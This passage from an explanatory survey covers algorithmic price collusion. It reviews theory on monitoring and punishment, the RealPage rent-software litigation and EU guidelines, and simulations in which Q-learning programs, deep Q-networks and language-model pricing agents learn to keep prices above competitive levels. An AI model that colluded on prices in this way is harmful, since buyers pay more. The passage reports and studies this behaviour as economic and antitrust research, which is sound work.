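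An experiment with language-model pricing agents suggests that access to a rival's prices helps them collude. When Keppo and colleagues gave one of two patient agents less access to its rival's price history, prices fell from 22% to 7% above the competitive level. This reduced collusion slightly more than making one agent impatient did.

### Fast reactions to noisy information

When information is poor, reacting faster can make collusion harder. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) studies two firms that sell identical goods, choose quantities and see only a noisy market price. As the time between decisions shrinks towards zero, the highest profit they can sustain falls to the competitive level.

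This is because a firm that decides more often has less information for each decision. In the four-seller example, a secret price cut takes 4 points of share from each rival, and the normal weekly swing is 3 points. The daily swing is about 8 points, because random variation averages out less over a single day. A seller that retaliates whenever it loses 4 points will do so by mistake about once in 11 weeks if it checks weekly, but about twice a week if it checks daily. It could wait for a larger daily loss, but then it would miss most real price cuts. Faster reactions reduce the gain from undercutting, but in this setting the losses from false alarms grow faster.

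Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why firms cannot sustain collusion by collecting information continuously but judging it only once a month if they can still change their output in between. After a good fortnight, a price war at the end of the month looks unlikely, so each firm is tempted to produce more. If the firms could openly choose how quickly to react, they would choose a moderate speed. But if each can choose secretly, each prefers to react as fast as possible, and collusion breaks down.

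In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's numerical example, full collusion would raise profit 12.5% above the competitive level, but firms that make 100 decisions a year can raise it by at most 1.5%. Their main proof is for two firms, though they say the result extends to more.

In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested the idea in a laboratory game with noisy prices. They varied how long players had to wait before changing their output and found that the usual advantage of reacting quickly disappeared.

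These results are consistent with the table of response delays because they apply to different markets. Sannikov and Skrzypacz assume that information arrives gradually and reflects only total supply. A cut in a posted price is sudden, and everyone can see who made it. Speed should therefore help online retailers with public prices to collude, but it may hinder collusion between producers of a bulk chemical who sell through private contracts and watch a fluctuating spot price.

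### Who pays for the punishment

Even when sellers know who cut the price, somebody has to punish the cut. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that a threat works only if the firms will want to carry it out. Going back to the competitive price meets this condition because it is itself an equilibrium, but it is expensive for the sellers who did nothing wrong. In the poster market with two sellers, a price war at €4 costs each seller €300 a day. With ten sellers, it costs each seller €60 a day, so the nine who didn't cut their price lose €540 between them and have more reason to overlook a single offence.

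If deterring undercutting requires a harsher punishment, with prices below the competitive level, each seller would rather leave the punishing to others. When one of ten sellers undercuts, each of the other nine can hope that the remaining eight will punish it, whereas in a market with two sellers only one is left to do so.

A low price also can't be aimed at one seller. In the four-seller logit market of the previous section, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 reduces each of the other three sellers' profits by more than half. If it means to punish one of them, the other two lose just as much. The cut also raises its own profit, so the other two can't easily tell whether it is punishing someone or undercutting them. If they respond with cuts of their own, one offence can turn into a general price war, and with more sellers there are more bystanders who might respond.

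Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a particular rival's sailings. Firms that publish their sales can also target a punishment. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004), in *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, show that in a class of markets where prices are hidden but sales are public, firms can't sustain any collusion if they punish everyone alike, but they can if a firm that sells too much is punished more harshly than the others.

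The cartel that produced lysine, an amino acid, used such an arrangement. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, it first tried to enforce a target price but failed because the members couldn't identify who was overproducing. They then had their trade association collect sales figures every month, and any company that sold more than its allotment had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. Such a scheme can work with many members, but they have to agree on it explicitly, and software that only sets prices can't make its owner buy a rival's product.

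Algorithms make punishment more credible because a program that automatically matches price cuts will keep doing so until someone changes it, whereas a manager may decide that a price war isn't worth the cost. Lamba and Zhuk's result depends on this temporary commitment as well as on speed. But the commitment doesn't make punishment less costly for the firm, and owners who face repeated price wars have good reason to replace the program.

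### Simulations with hidden output

Green and Porter thought it natural to assume that firms would need an explicit agreement to set up a scheme as complicated as theirs. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021) tested whether Q-learning programs could learn a similar scheme by themselves. Each program chose one of 15 output levels based only on the previous market price. Demand was randomly high or low, so about a third of the possible prices did not reveal how much a program's rival had produced.

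Two programs reached an average profit gain Δ of 76%. When the researchers forced one to overproduce, the other raised its output, and both then gradually returned to their earlier levels. The programs responded in the same way when demand was low, so price wars also broke out when neither program had overproduced. Their memory covered only one period and couldn't record how long a war had lasted, but the wars ended because each round of punishment was milder than the one before.

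By comparison, programs that could see each other's output had a profit gain of 84% with constant demand and 80% with random demand. After allowing for the effect of random demand, Calzolari and colleagues estimate that hidden output reduced the profit gain by about 9 percentage points. With much larger swings in demand, it reduced the gain by about 17 points, to 72%. Poor information therefore weakened collusion between two programs but did not prevent it. However, the programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which would take far too long in most markets unless firms trained them beforehand.

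More information did not always help. When demand was constant, programs that saw only the market price reached a profit gain of 90%, compared with 84% for those that saw each other's output. Their tables had 555 cells instead of 3,375, so they could try each option more often. Calzolari and colleagues suggest this as one explanation, and simpler strategies as another. The same trade-off could limit software that tracks every rival separately, because its table grows with each additional seller. A program that recorded only the lowest rival price would avoid this, but it couldn't tell which seller had cut its price.

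The profit gain was 73% with three programs and 67% with four, so collusion weakened as firms were added, but most of it remained. This only partly tests Stigler's argument, because all the programs saw the same market price. Additional sellers make cheating harder to detect when each firm sees only its own sales, but they didn't here. The decline therefore more likely reflects weaker incentives or harder learning than a failure to detect cheating.

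## Reaching a common price without communication

So far we have asked whether sellers would keep charging a high price if they all expected each other to charge it. Without communicating, they may never come to expect the same price, even if collusion would benefit all of them.

At δ = 0.95, sellers in Werner's market of 60 buyers could sustain a price of 2, 3 or 4, whether there are two sellers or ten. If each seller picked one of these prices at random, two sellers would choose the same price a third of the time, while ten would do so about once in 20,000 attempts. Sellers can adjust their prices afterwards, but one that charges 4 and sees a rival at 3 can't tell whether the rival is undercutting it or trying to collude at 3. It should punish the rival in the first case and perhaps match its price in the second.

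### How sure sellers must be of each other

Even if 4 is the obvious price, a seller that charges it takes a risk. Suppose each seller in Werner's market has two options. It can hold, which means charging 4 until someone cuts and 1 from then on, or it can cut to 3 at once. With two sellers and δ = 0.95, the options are worth the following amounts today:

| | Rival holds | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
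| Hold | 2,400 | 570 |
| Cut | 750 | 660 |

The 2,400 is the value of earning 120 in every round. The 570 is the value of earning nothing in this round and 30 in every later one. A seller that cuts its price also gets the 570 from later rounds, plus 180 in this round if it cuts alone or 90 if both cut.

Holding earns a seller 1,650 more than cutting if its rival holds, and 90 less if the rival cuts. If p is the probability that the rival holds, holding is worthwhile when 1,650p ≥ 90(1 − p). This requires p to be at least about 5%, so two sellers need very little trust in each other to hold.

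With n sellers, holding pays off only if all n − 1 rivals hold, and if they decide independently, the chance of this is p^(n−1). The seller then earns 240/n now and 180/n more than the competitive profit in each later round, worth 3,660/n in total. If anyone cuts, it gets nothing extra. A seller that cuts shares 180 with any others that cut at the same time, and its average share works out at (1 + p + … + p^(n−1))/n. Holding is at least as good as cutting if

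3,660 × p^(n−1) ≥ 180 × (1 + p + … + p^(n−1))

For three sellers, this becomes 3,660p² ≥ 180(1 + p + p²), so p must be at least 25%. A rougher calculation, in which a cutter never shares the market with more than one other, gives 28% for three sellers, 48% for four and 88% for ten. The exact figures are slightly lower:

| Sellers | Chance of holding needed from each rival | Resulting chance that all rivals hold | δ* | δ needed if each rival's chance is 50% |
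|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 25% | 6% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 44% | 8% | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 57% | 11% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 87% | 28% | 0.90 | 0.999 |

Most of the increase comes from having more rivals, any one of which could spoil the arrangement. With ten sellers, holding the price is worthwhile even if it fails 72% of the time, but for nine independent rivals to all hold the other 28% of the time, each must be 87% likely to hold. With twenty sellers, the most that can sustain this price, each seller would have to be 99.8% sure of each rival.

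The critical discount factor δ* misses this risk because its formula leaves out what a seller earns when it holds its price and a rival cuts. In *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, Spagnolo and Blonski make this criticism of standard models of collusion. They find that cooperation is often possible but implausible, because it is too risky compared with never cooperating. The published version (Blonski and Spagnolo, 2015) develops a measure of how risky cooperation is for two players. The measure is related to risk dominance. In a simple two-player game, the risk-dominant option is the one that is better if the other player is equally likely to choose either. The last column of the table applies the same fifty-fifty test to Werner's market. At δ = 0.95, cooperation passes the test with four sellers but fails with five.

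Experimental economists use a similar measure, called the basin of attraction for always defecting. It is the range of beliefs about how likely the other player is to cooperate for which a person would rather defect at once than try to cooperate. In Werner's market with two sellers, it runs from 0% to 5%. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2025) reports that controlled experiments have confirmed that this measure predicts behaviour in two-player games, and extends it to more players. But in some laboratory sessions where cooperation was the better bet, people cooperated less as they gained experience. Cooperation reached high levels only when it paid well and the game was likely to continue.

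In the calculation, a single failure ends collusion forever, which is harsher than in real markets. Sellers that could try again after a short price war would need less trust. Learning programs don't form beliefs as people do, but they still respond to how often their rivals hold their prices. If each program tries a random price in 5% of rounds, a single rival holds its price 95% of the time, but nine rivals all hold theirs only 63% of the time.

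Faster repricing helps sellers reach a common price less than it helps them punish deviations. At δ = 0.999, the textbook market can sustain collusion among up to 1,000 sellers, but ten sellers in Werner's market must still expect each rival to hold with a probability of 50%. To reduce that probability to 10%, δ would have to be within about a billionth of 1. The OECD's argument that speed makes the number of firms unimportant therefore applies much more to sustaining a high price than to reaching one.

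### Obvious prices, leaders and identical programs

Sellers can agree on a price without talking if one price stands out. Economists call this a focal price. In the poster market, €10 is a round number and the most buyers will pay. Software can make some prices stand out more, such as when many sellers use a default setting that rounds to the nearest price ending in 99 cents. Sellers can use a focal price to decide which price to try, but they have no assurance that the others will hold it.

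Focal prices are also harder to find when firms have different costs, because the firm with lower costs prefers a lower price. In laboratory experiments without communication, people have failed to collude in such markets. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (Martin, Normann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Q-learning programs have the same difficulty. Two programs chose quantities, first with equal costs of 19 per unit and then with increasingly unequal costs, ending with 1 for one firm and 37 for the other.

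In every version, the programs ended at or close to a division of profits in which neither firm could earn more without the other earning less. The division best matched a rule under which both firms' profits rise by the same proportion above the competitive level. The programs seem to have solved a problem that people fail to solve, although nobody had told them what a fair division was. But with only two firms, they had just one division to settle, and each program had to adapt to only one other.

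A price leader can reduce the uncertainty if everyone is certain that it will hold its price. With two sellers, the follower then has no doubt left. With three, the confidence a follower needs in the remaining rival falls from 25% to 8%. With ten, the confidence it needs in each remaining rival falls only from 87% to 85%, because it is still unsure about eight of them.

Raising the price first is also expensive in a winner-takes-all market, because the leader sells nothing until the last rival has followed. That last rival can earn 180 in one round by charging 3, compared with 24 if it follows. In a logit market, the leader keeps some of its buyers while it waits, so it can afford to wait longer.

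Identical software could help far more. The table assumes that rivals decide independently, but copies of one program, given similar data, may all hold or all cut. If a seller knows that its rivals will all make the same choice, only one thing is uncertain, however many rivals there are. Holding is then worthwhile if

3,660p/n ≥ 180p + 180(1 − p)/n

where p is now the chance that all of them hold. The requirement is 5% with two sellers, 6% with four and only 9% with ten, compared with 87% for ten independent rivals. Different programs trained on the same data might achieve a weaker form of this effect, and experiments that mix different language models, discussed later, test it.

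For this to work, sellers have to know that their rivals use the same program, and the copies have to behave alike in practice. Different settings, costs or random experiments would make them less alike. Even identical programs may all cut their prices. Similarity between programs also doesn't reduce what each seller gains from undercutting, so δ* for ten sellers remains 0.90.

### When one vendor prices for many sellers

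The incentive to undercut changes only if someone other than the seller sets the price. Suppose ten sellers in Werner's market hand their pricing to two vendors, with five sellers each, and each vendor maximises its clients' joint profit. A vendor that holds the price earns 120 per round for its clients. A vendor that undercuts earns them 180 once and then 30 per round. These payoffs are the same as with two sellers, so δ* falls from 0.90 to 0.40. If one vendor priced for all ten, it could charge 4 without relying on trust or punishment.

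A vendor that serves only part of the market has less effect. If it prices for six of the ten sellers and the other four set their own prices, there are five independent decision-makers. An independent seller then needs each of the other four decision-makers to hold with a probability of about 70%, rather than each of nine with a probability of 87%. But its δ* is still 0.90, because the seller still has a tenth of the collusive profit to lose and 60 buyers to win.

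In a logit market, a vendor can raise prices even if it doesn't serve every seller. The next table uses the four-seller market from the earlier sections. The vendor sets the price that maximizes its clients' combined profit, and every other seller sets the price that maximizes its own. No one threatens punishment, and gains are measured relative to competitive profit.

| Sellers using the vendor | Vendor's price | Others' price | Gain of each client | Gain of each other seller |
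|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.33 | – | 0% |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.35 | 8% | 21% |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.41 | 38% | 96% |
| 4 | 2.05 | – | 147% | – |

Sellers outside the arrangement gain more than the vendor's clients, because they win buyers from those clients. In this example, though, an outsider still does better by joining. Joining two existing clients raises its gain from 21% to 38%, and the last outsider to join raises its gain from 96% to 147%. Each new client makes it worthwhile for the vendor to set higher prices, which benefits the newcomer more than losing buyers through its own price increase hurts it.

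This is not collusion as defined at the beginning, because the high price doesn't depend on punishment. It is closer to a merger of only the firms' pricing departments. The arrangement depends on clients following the vendor's price. When all four sellers charge 2.05, a seller that overrides the software and undercuts the others can raise its profit by about three quarters for as long as they don't respond. If clients can easily override the price, there are four decision-makers again, and the vendor needs some way to keep them from undercutting.

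So the number of independent decision-makers depends on how many sellers use the same vendor and how often they follow its recommendations. In American law, the vendor's knowledge matters too. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites Harrington's work on third-party pricing for the view that current standards make it illegal for a third party to coordinate sellers on an algorithm known to raise prices above the competitive level.

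### RealPage

The best-known dispute over shared pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose programs recommend rents to apartment landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants filed a series of lawsuits against the company and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). These landlords operate in many cities, so they don't all compete with one another. But even a single city can have far more landlords than could plausibly reach a common rent independently, so RealPage is a test of whether shared software can help that many competitors do so.

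The US government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how the software allegedly worked. Two of RealPage's products used confidential data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, to recommend rents to each landlord. Rules called guardrails overrode the normal calculation in ways that tended to push rents up. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage arranged for its users.

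The states' complaint alleges that RealPage pushed property managers to accept its recommendations automatically, according to *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield*, a press release from the Oregon Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026). In the four-seller example, automatic acceptance would mean that one decision-maker set all the prices instead of four.

The Justice Department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, alleging that other vendors could not compete without similar data agreements with landlords. If so, the data that make the software useful also keep the number of vendors small, even where there are many landlords.

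RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reports. Its main terms affect coordination in different ways:

- When it recommends a rent, the software can use only the landlord's own data and public information, with narrow exceptions.
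- RealPage can train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Competing properties with different owners can't share the same substitute data or demand curves when they lack enough history of their own.
- RealPage can't prevent or hinder landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and each landlord must set its own rules for accepting recommendations automatically.

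The first three terms make landlords' recommendations less alike, and the last makes landlords more independent of the vendor. But the settlement doesn't limit how many landlords in a city can use RealPage. Those who do will still get recommendations from the same models, so their pricing may remain more similar than if each had developed its own software.

Other cases continue. In autumn 2026, a court refused to dismiss the claims of a group of states against RealPage and three landlords, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). The District of Columbia's own case was due to go before a jury in March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge has cancelled that date. In Tennessee, a federal court approved class settlements between renters and dozens of landlords in October 2026. The settlement fund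 is $359,925,000, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right.

None of these settlements or rulings establishes that the software raised rents. Morrison Foerster also describes a related case, in which a federal appeals court in July 2026 revived a lawsuit over a pricing platform shared by hotels in Atlantic City. The court found the complaint sufficient because the hotels allegedly gave the platform current confidential data, knew their competitors were doing the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. It was considering whether the allegations, if true, would break the law, so its ruling doesn't establish that the platform raised prices. The alleged facts are similar to those that reduce the number of independent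 decision-makers in the examples above.

### Better forecasts or coordinated prices?

RealPage argues that its software improves landlords' decisions without coordinating them. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* quotes a statement made on the company's behalf that it helps operators make "informed, independent decisions". The company also says its data have historically pushed rents down, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025).

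The argument is sound in theory. A vendor that sees many buildings can notice a fall in demand before any single landlord and recommend lower rents, which fills apartments that would otherwise stay empty. When demand rises, it recommends higher rents to everyone. Rents then move together, as they would under collusion, although each landlord is only responding to better information. Hartline and colleagues give a simpler example. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher on weekdays, and they are not colluding when they all charge more then.

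Parallel prices are therefore inconclusive, and a better test is whether each recommendation is the best price for that client alone, given what its rivals charge. In the four-seller example with two clients, the vendor recommends 1.43 because this maximises the clients' joint profit. A vendor that only forecast demand would recommend about 1.34 to each of them, because a client that cuts its price from 1.43 to that level earns nearly 4% more if no other seller changes its price.

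Hartline and colleagues propose an audit based on this idea. The program records its prices and results, and a statistical test estimates how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. If the seller could have earned much more, it was not setting the best price for itself. The audit tests each seller separately and allows sellers to use shared information about demand, so a vendor that only forecasts demand well could pass.

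They acknowledge that a seller could pass the test while still charging too much, either by acting as if its costs were higher than they are or by ignoring information that would lead it to lower its prices. A shared vendor could do either for all its clients at once. They suggest that regulators could prevent the first problem for pricing tools into which sellers enter their costs, by requiring prices that are competitive at those costs.

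The same vendor's software may lower some rents through better forecasts and raise others through guardrails. A vendor that predicts demand well can also help landlords notice when a competitor is secretly offering discounts. The later section on real markets examines whether the software has raised or lowered rents overall.

### The European Commission's 2026 guidelines

European law addresses shared pricing software partly through its rules on dominant firms. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, which several firms can hold together. In guidelines adopted in September 2026, the European Commission (2026) explains that this "collective dominance" can arise from tacit coordination, even if the firms have no agreement or ownership links.

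The Commission examines whether firms can reach a common understanding, observe whether the others follow it, deter departures from it, and prevent competitors or customers from undermining it. It still takes the classical view that reaching an understanding is typically easier for a few firms than for many. It also says that this is easier when firms are similar or have a focal point.

But the Commission says that firms that differ may still coordinate by following the market leader, and that algorithms supplied by online platforms or other third parties may make coordination easier "even in markets characterised by asymmetries". It adds that AI and algorithms can make rivals' conduct easier to observe in markets that would otherwise be less transparent. It therefore thinks authorities could establish collective dominance of this kind more often as more firms use algorithms, although they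 have rarely brought such cases.

In its statement about third-party algorithms, the Commission addresses differences between firms and doesn't claim that such algorithms cancel the effect of having many firms. The examples above support that caution, since a shared vendor removes the difficulty of coordinating many sellers only if most of them use it and follow its prices.

The guidelines cover only exclusionary abuses, which the European Commission describes in *Application of Article 102 TFEU* as behaviour that excludes competitors from the market. Holding a dominant position is not unlawful. Landlords who tacitly reached a high rent through shared software would not break these rules by charging it, but they might if they used their joint position to keep a new competitor out.

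## Simulations of learning algorithms as firms are added

The arithmetic so far suggests that adding sellers reduces collusion, because undercutting becomes more profitable and more sellers have to arrive at the same price. To see whether learning algorithms behave this way, researchers have run them in simulated markets with different numbers of sellers and recorded where prices settled.

### Two to four Q-learning programs

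Most of this work builds on the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues. Their Q-learning programs sell in the logit market described earlier, with a discount factor of 0.95. Each program chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and remembers only the previous round's prices. The programs choose at random at first and gradually experiment less. A run ends when no program has changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times and averaged the profits.

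The profit gain Δ was 85% with two programs, 64% with three and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the others still retaliated and then gradually returned to high prices. The retaliation was generally longer and harsher with three or four programs than with two. This fits the theory, since a larger gain from undercutting takes a larger punishment to cancel.

The same profit gain Δ can mean different prices with different numbers of sellers, so the next table shows the price that would produce each Δ if all sellers charged the same price.

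| Sellers | Δ | Competitive price | Price that gives this Δ | Excess over competitive price | Excess at the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 1.47 | 1.77 | 20% | 31% |
| 3 | 64% | 1.37 | 1.66 | 21% | 46% |
| 4 | 56% | 1.33 | 1.63 | 22% | 54% |

Buyers pay less with four sellers than with two, but only because the competitive price is lower. The programs' price stays about 20% above the competitive price as sellers are added. Δ falls because four sellers could gain much more from full collusion than two, and the programs get a smaller share of that gain. These prices are approximate because runs settled at different levels, but they suggest that the fall in Δ overstates how much the third and fourth sellers weakened collusion in this market.

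Incentives explain only part of the fall in Δ. At a discount factor of 0.95, even ten sellers could sustain the monopoly price in this market. The learning problem also became harder, because the table of estimates has 3,375 cells with two programs, about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four. Calvano and colleagues nevertheless kept the same schedule of experiments. With two programs, random experiments alone try each cell about 20 times. By the same calculation, they try each cell about once with three programs, and with four they miss about 19 cells in 20. To try each cell as often as with two programs, the experiments would have to last about 20 times as long with three and over 400 times as long with four.

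When the researchers let three programs experiment more and lowered their learning rate to match, Δ rose from 64% to about 75%. This recovered about half of the 21 points lost by adding the third program, so at least about half of the decline seems to come from poor learning. The remaining gap is 10 points, or up to 15 if two programs also use the best settings, which can bring them to about 90%. Weaker incentives may not explain all of this gap, because the extra experiments only partly made up for the larger table. At 75%, three sellers would charge about 1.73, or 26% above the competitive price.

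Results from Calzolari and colleagues' quantity-setting programs support this reading. The programs received only the market price as input, so each extra firm enlarged their tables much less, and their profit gain fell only from 76% with two programs to 67% with four.

### Deep Q-networks with up to ten sellers

If table size were the main obstacle to collusion among many sellers, deep Q-networks should collude much more successfully, because they don't have to try every combination of prices.

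*Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* (Hettich, 2021) tested this in the same logit market with two to ten sellers. The sellers' neural networks played 100,000 rounds and learned from random samples of the last 5,000. The profit gain was 63% with two sellers and 30% with three. It fell below 20% with more sellers and disappeared by seven at the latest. Larger networks, five times as many rounds and a refined training method made no significant difference.

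The networks learned faster. Calvano's programs needed 850,000 rounds on average in one typical setting, which Hettich calculates would take more than three years at the fastest repricing rate on Amazon. Two networks started to raise their prices after about 20,000 rounds, or four weeks at that rate. Slow learning is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that two networks could collude in practice than to doubt that two Q-learning tables could.

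Dawid, Harting and Neugart (2024), in *Deep Q-learning of prices in oligopolies*, trained networks for 500,000 rounds in the same market, using only the latest round at each step. They made 100 runs for each number of sellers from two to five. The average profit gain was 96% with two sellers and still close to 100% with three. With four sellers, prices ranged from competitive to near-monopoly levels, with about 20% of runs close to the competitive price and about 10% close to the monopoly price. With five sellers, most runs ended near the competitive price, and fewer than one in ten had a profit gain above 25%.

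The result for five sellers held across all 400 combinations of learning rate and exploration that Dawid and colleagues tried. The average profit gain stayed below 20% in all of them and well below 10% in many. With five sellers, a gain of 10% means a price only about 4% above the competitive level.

| Programs | 2 sellers | 3 sellers | 4 sellers | 5 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (Calvano and colleagues) | 85% | 64% | 56% | – |
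| Q-learning (Hettich) | 67% | 30% | 27% | – |
| DQN (Hettich) | 63% | 30% | below 20% | below 20% |
| DQN (Dawid and colleagues) | 96% | near 100% | widely spread | near 0% |

Replacing the table with a network didn't remove the effect of additional sellers. With three sellers, collusive profits held up better in Dawid's simulations than in Calvano's, but they collapsed once there were five.

The table also shows that the profit gain depends heavily on technical choices, ranging from 30% to nearly 100% in the same market with three sellers. The two sets of Q-learning results differ partly because Hettich's programs started with all estimates at zero, whereas Calvano's started with the profits they would earn if rivals chose prices at random. Hettich's programs also experimented about half as much. The training method seems to matter for the networks. When Dawid and colleagues trained theirs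 on samples of past rounds, as Hettich did, the profit gain fell more steeply as sellers were added, and most runs with four sellers had a profit gain below 30%.

Collusion weakens in the simulations as sellers are added, but no particular number of sellers reliably ends it. Dawid and colleagues conclude that authorities need to worry about learning algorithms only in highly concentrated markets. That may be too reassuring, because they tested only one family of algorithms, and giving the algorithms a better description of rivals' prices can change the result.

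### What programs see of their rivals

Hettich found such an improvement by giving the networks the average, lowest and highest of the sellers' last prices instead of every seller's last price. These three figures are enough to show the general price level and whether any seller has departed from it. The profit gain with three sellers rose from 30% to 57%, and it was 36% with four sellers and 27% with five. The summary presumably helped because the networks no longer had to separate real price cuts from small fluctuations.

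With six or more sellers, the profit gain again fell below 20% and towards zero. A better summary can therefore extend collusion to a few more sellers, but with this one the number of sellers still mattered. Hettich expects that other expert knowledge, such as a direct measure of how willing a rival is to cooperate, might extend collusion further.

A 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak seems to contradict this decline. They simulated Q-learning programs that chose quantities, and total output stayed well below the competitive level with any number of firms from two to six. Dawid and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to the information the programs recorded. Each program tracked only its own output and the total output of its rivals, so its table didn't grow with the number of firms. This summary leaves out nothing important in a market where only total output affects the price, but in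 the logit market the individual prices matter as well.

However, these results are weak evidence of collusion. Calvano and colleagues point out that Waltman and Kaymak also tested programs that had no memory and ignored future profit, and these restricted output even more. Such programs can't punish rivals or be deterred by punishment, so at least some of the high prices probably came from a failure to learn the most profitable output. The results therefore don't show that punishment works as well among six firms as among fewer.

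A market can also have more sellers than learning algorithms. When Hettich added a third seller that always charged the lowest price from the previous round, the two networks still reached a profit gain of 73%, about the same as without it. The third seller never starts a price cut, so it adds no experimentation of its own, but it does follow any cut the networks make. Learning algorithms might therefore coordinate more easily in a market with two learners and eight sellers following such a rule than in a market with five learners. Hettich didn't test such a market, and each of the ten sellers would still have a small share of the profit and a large gain from undercutting.

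### Programs and people in the same market

In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more, according to a review by Potters and Suetens that Calvano and colleagues quote. Huck, Normann and Oechssler summed up the pattern in the title of their 2004 paper, "Two are few and four are many". Later experiments are less clear-cut. Calvano and colleagues cite Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), among others, for cases in which three or four people coordinated about as well as their programs.

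Based on this evidence, Calvano and colleagues thought that collusion declined more slowly among programs than among people as firms were added. But the people had played in different markets from the programs. Werner tested both in the winner-takes-all market used earlier, where the competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4.

Werner trained Q-learning programs in 10 million simulated markets for each number of sellers. For the comparison with human subjects, he chose settings that produced a profitable program that was hard to exploit and could return to a high price after a cut. The human subjects played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, each against different opponents. They could not communicate, and the chance of another round was always 95%, which matches the programs' discount factor.

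| | Two sellers: price | Two sellers: Δ | Three sellers: price | Three sellers: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 3.97 | 99% | 2.26 | 42% |
| People, first game | 2.14 | 38% | 1.57 | 19% |
| People, third game | 2.84 | 61% | 2.40 | 47% |

Adding a third seller reduced the programs' price by 1.72 but the experienced people's price by only 0.44, the opposite of what we would expect if software made the number of firms matter less. Programs colluded far better than people when there were two sellers. With three sellers, programs did better only until people gained experience, and in the third game there was no significant difference.

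The human figures are imprecise because they come from only ten independent groups in two-seller markets and seven in three-seller markets. In the third game, the difference between two and three human sellers was not statistically significant. But the programs' advantage with two sellers was significant in every game, and doubling the number of games didn't change the conclusions.

The programs' decline here more likely comes from the stronger incentive to undercut and the difficulty of finding a punishment that offsets it. A shortage of experiments can't explain the decline, although it can in the logit market. With only six possible prices, the table for three sellers has 1,296 cells, and with Werner's settings the programs try each cell about 180 times through random experiments alone.

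Werner's most successful programs, which use a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, show why this is difficult. They charge 4 if everyone charged 4 in the previous round, and respond to any departure from that price by charging 1. Once everyone has charged 1, they go back to 4, so a price cut leads to one round of punishment.

With two sellers, one round of punishment is enough to deter undercutting. An undercutter gains 60 and then loses 90 in the next round, which is worth 85.5 today. With three sellers, an undercutter gains 100 and loses only 60, worth 57 today, so undercutting is profitable if the punishment lasts one round. The punishment has to last at least two rounds with three sellers, three rounds with four sellers and twelve rounds with ten. Programs that remember only one round can't track how long a punishment has lasted, so they can prolong it only by moving through a series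 of different prices, using each price to determine the next.

Werner found such sequences among the best programs for three sellers, and 81% of them appeared only once. Each group had developed its own sequence, which worked only among programs that had trained together. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found in a 2022 study that collusion broke down when they moved trained programs from one environment to another. If firms train their software before using it, collusion among more sellers may therefore require more rivals to behave as they did in training.

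With three sellers, many programs did not learn to punish undercutting effectively. Undercutting was unprofitable in 81% of runs with two sellers but only 63% with three, and the share of programs that didn't punish it at all rose from 2% to 38%. The average price of 2.26 therefore reflects both genuine collusion and high prices that a better program could have profitably undercut.

### Markets that mix people and programs

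In many real markets only some sellers use pricing software. Werner therefore also let people compete with the best program, which by then had stopped learning. The participants knew which sellers used a program but not how it worked. Across all three games, the average prices were:

| Sellers in the market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one program | 2.61 |
| Two programs | 3.97 |
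| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one program | 1.32 |
| One person, two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

In the two-seller market, replacing one person with a program made no significant difference to the price. With three sellers, one program seemed to make the market more competitive, although the evidence is weaker. Both people had to charge 4 at the same time before the program would keep charging it, and most pairs didn't. With two programs, only one person had to work out the strategy, and prices were higher than with one program.

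That person could also exploit the programs. By charging 3 whenever the programs went back to 4, and 1 in the next round, the person earned 180 and 20 in alternating rounds, an average of 100 compared with 80 from cooperating. With a single program, the same strategy yields an average of 105, less than the 120 from cooperating. About 29% of people exploited the programs in each market, but the share that cooperated was 61% in the market with one program and 48% in the market with two.

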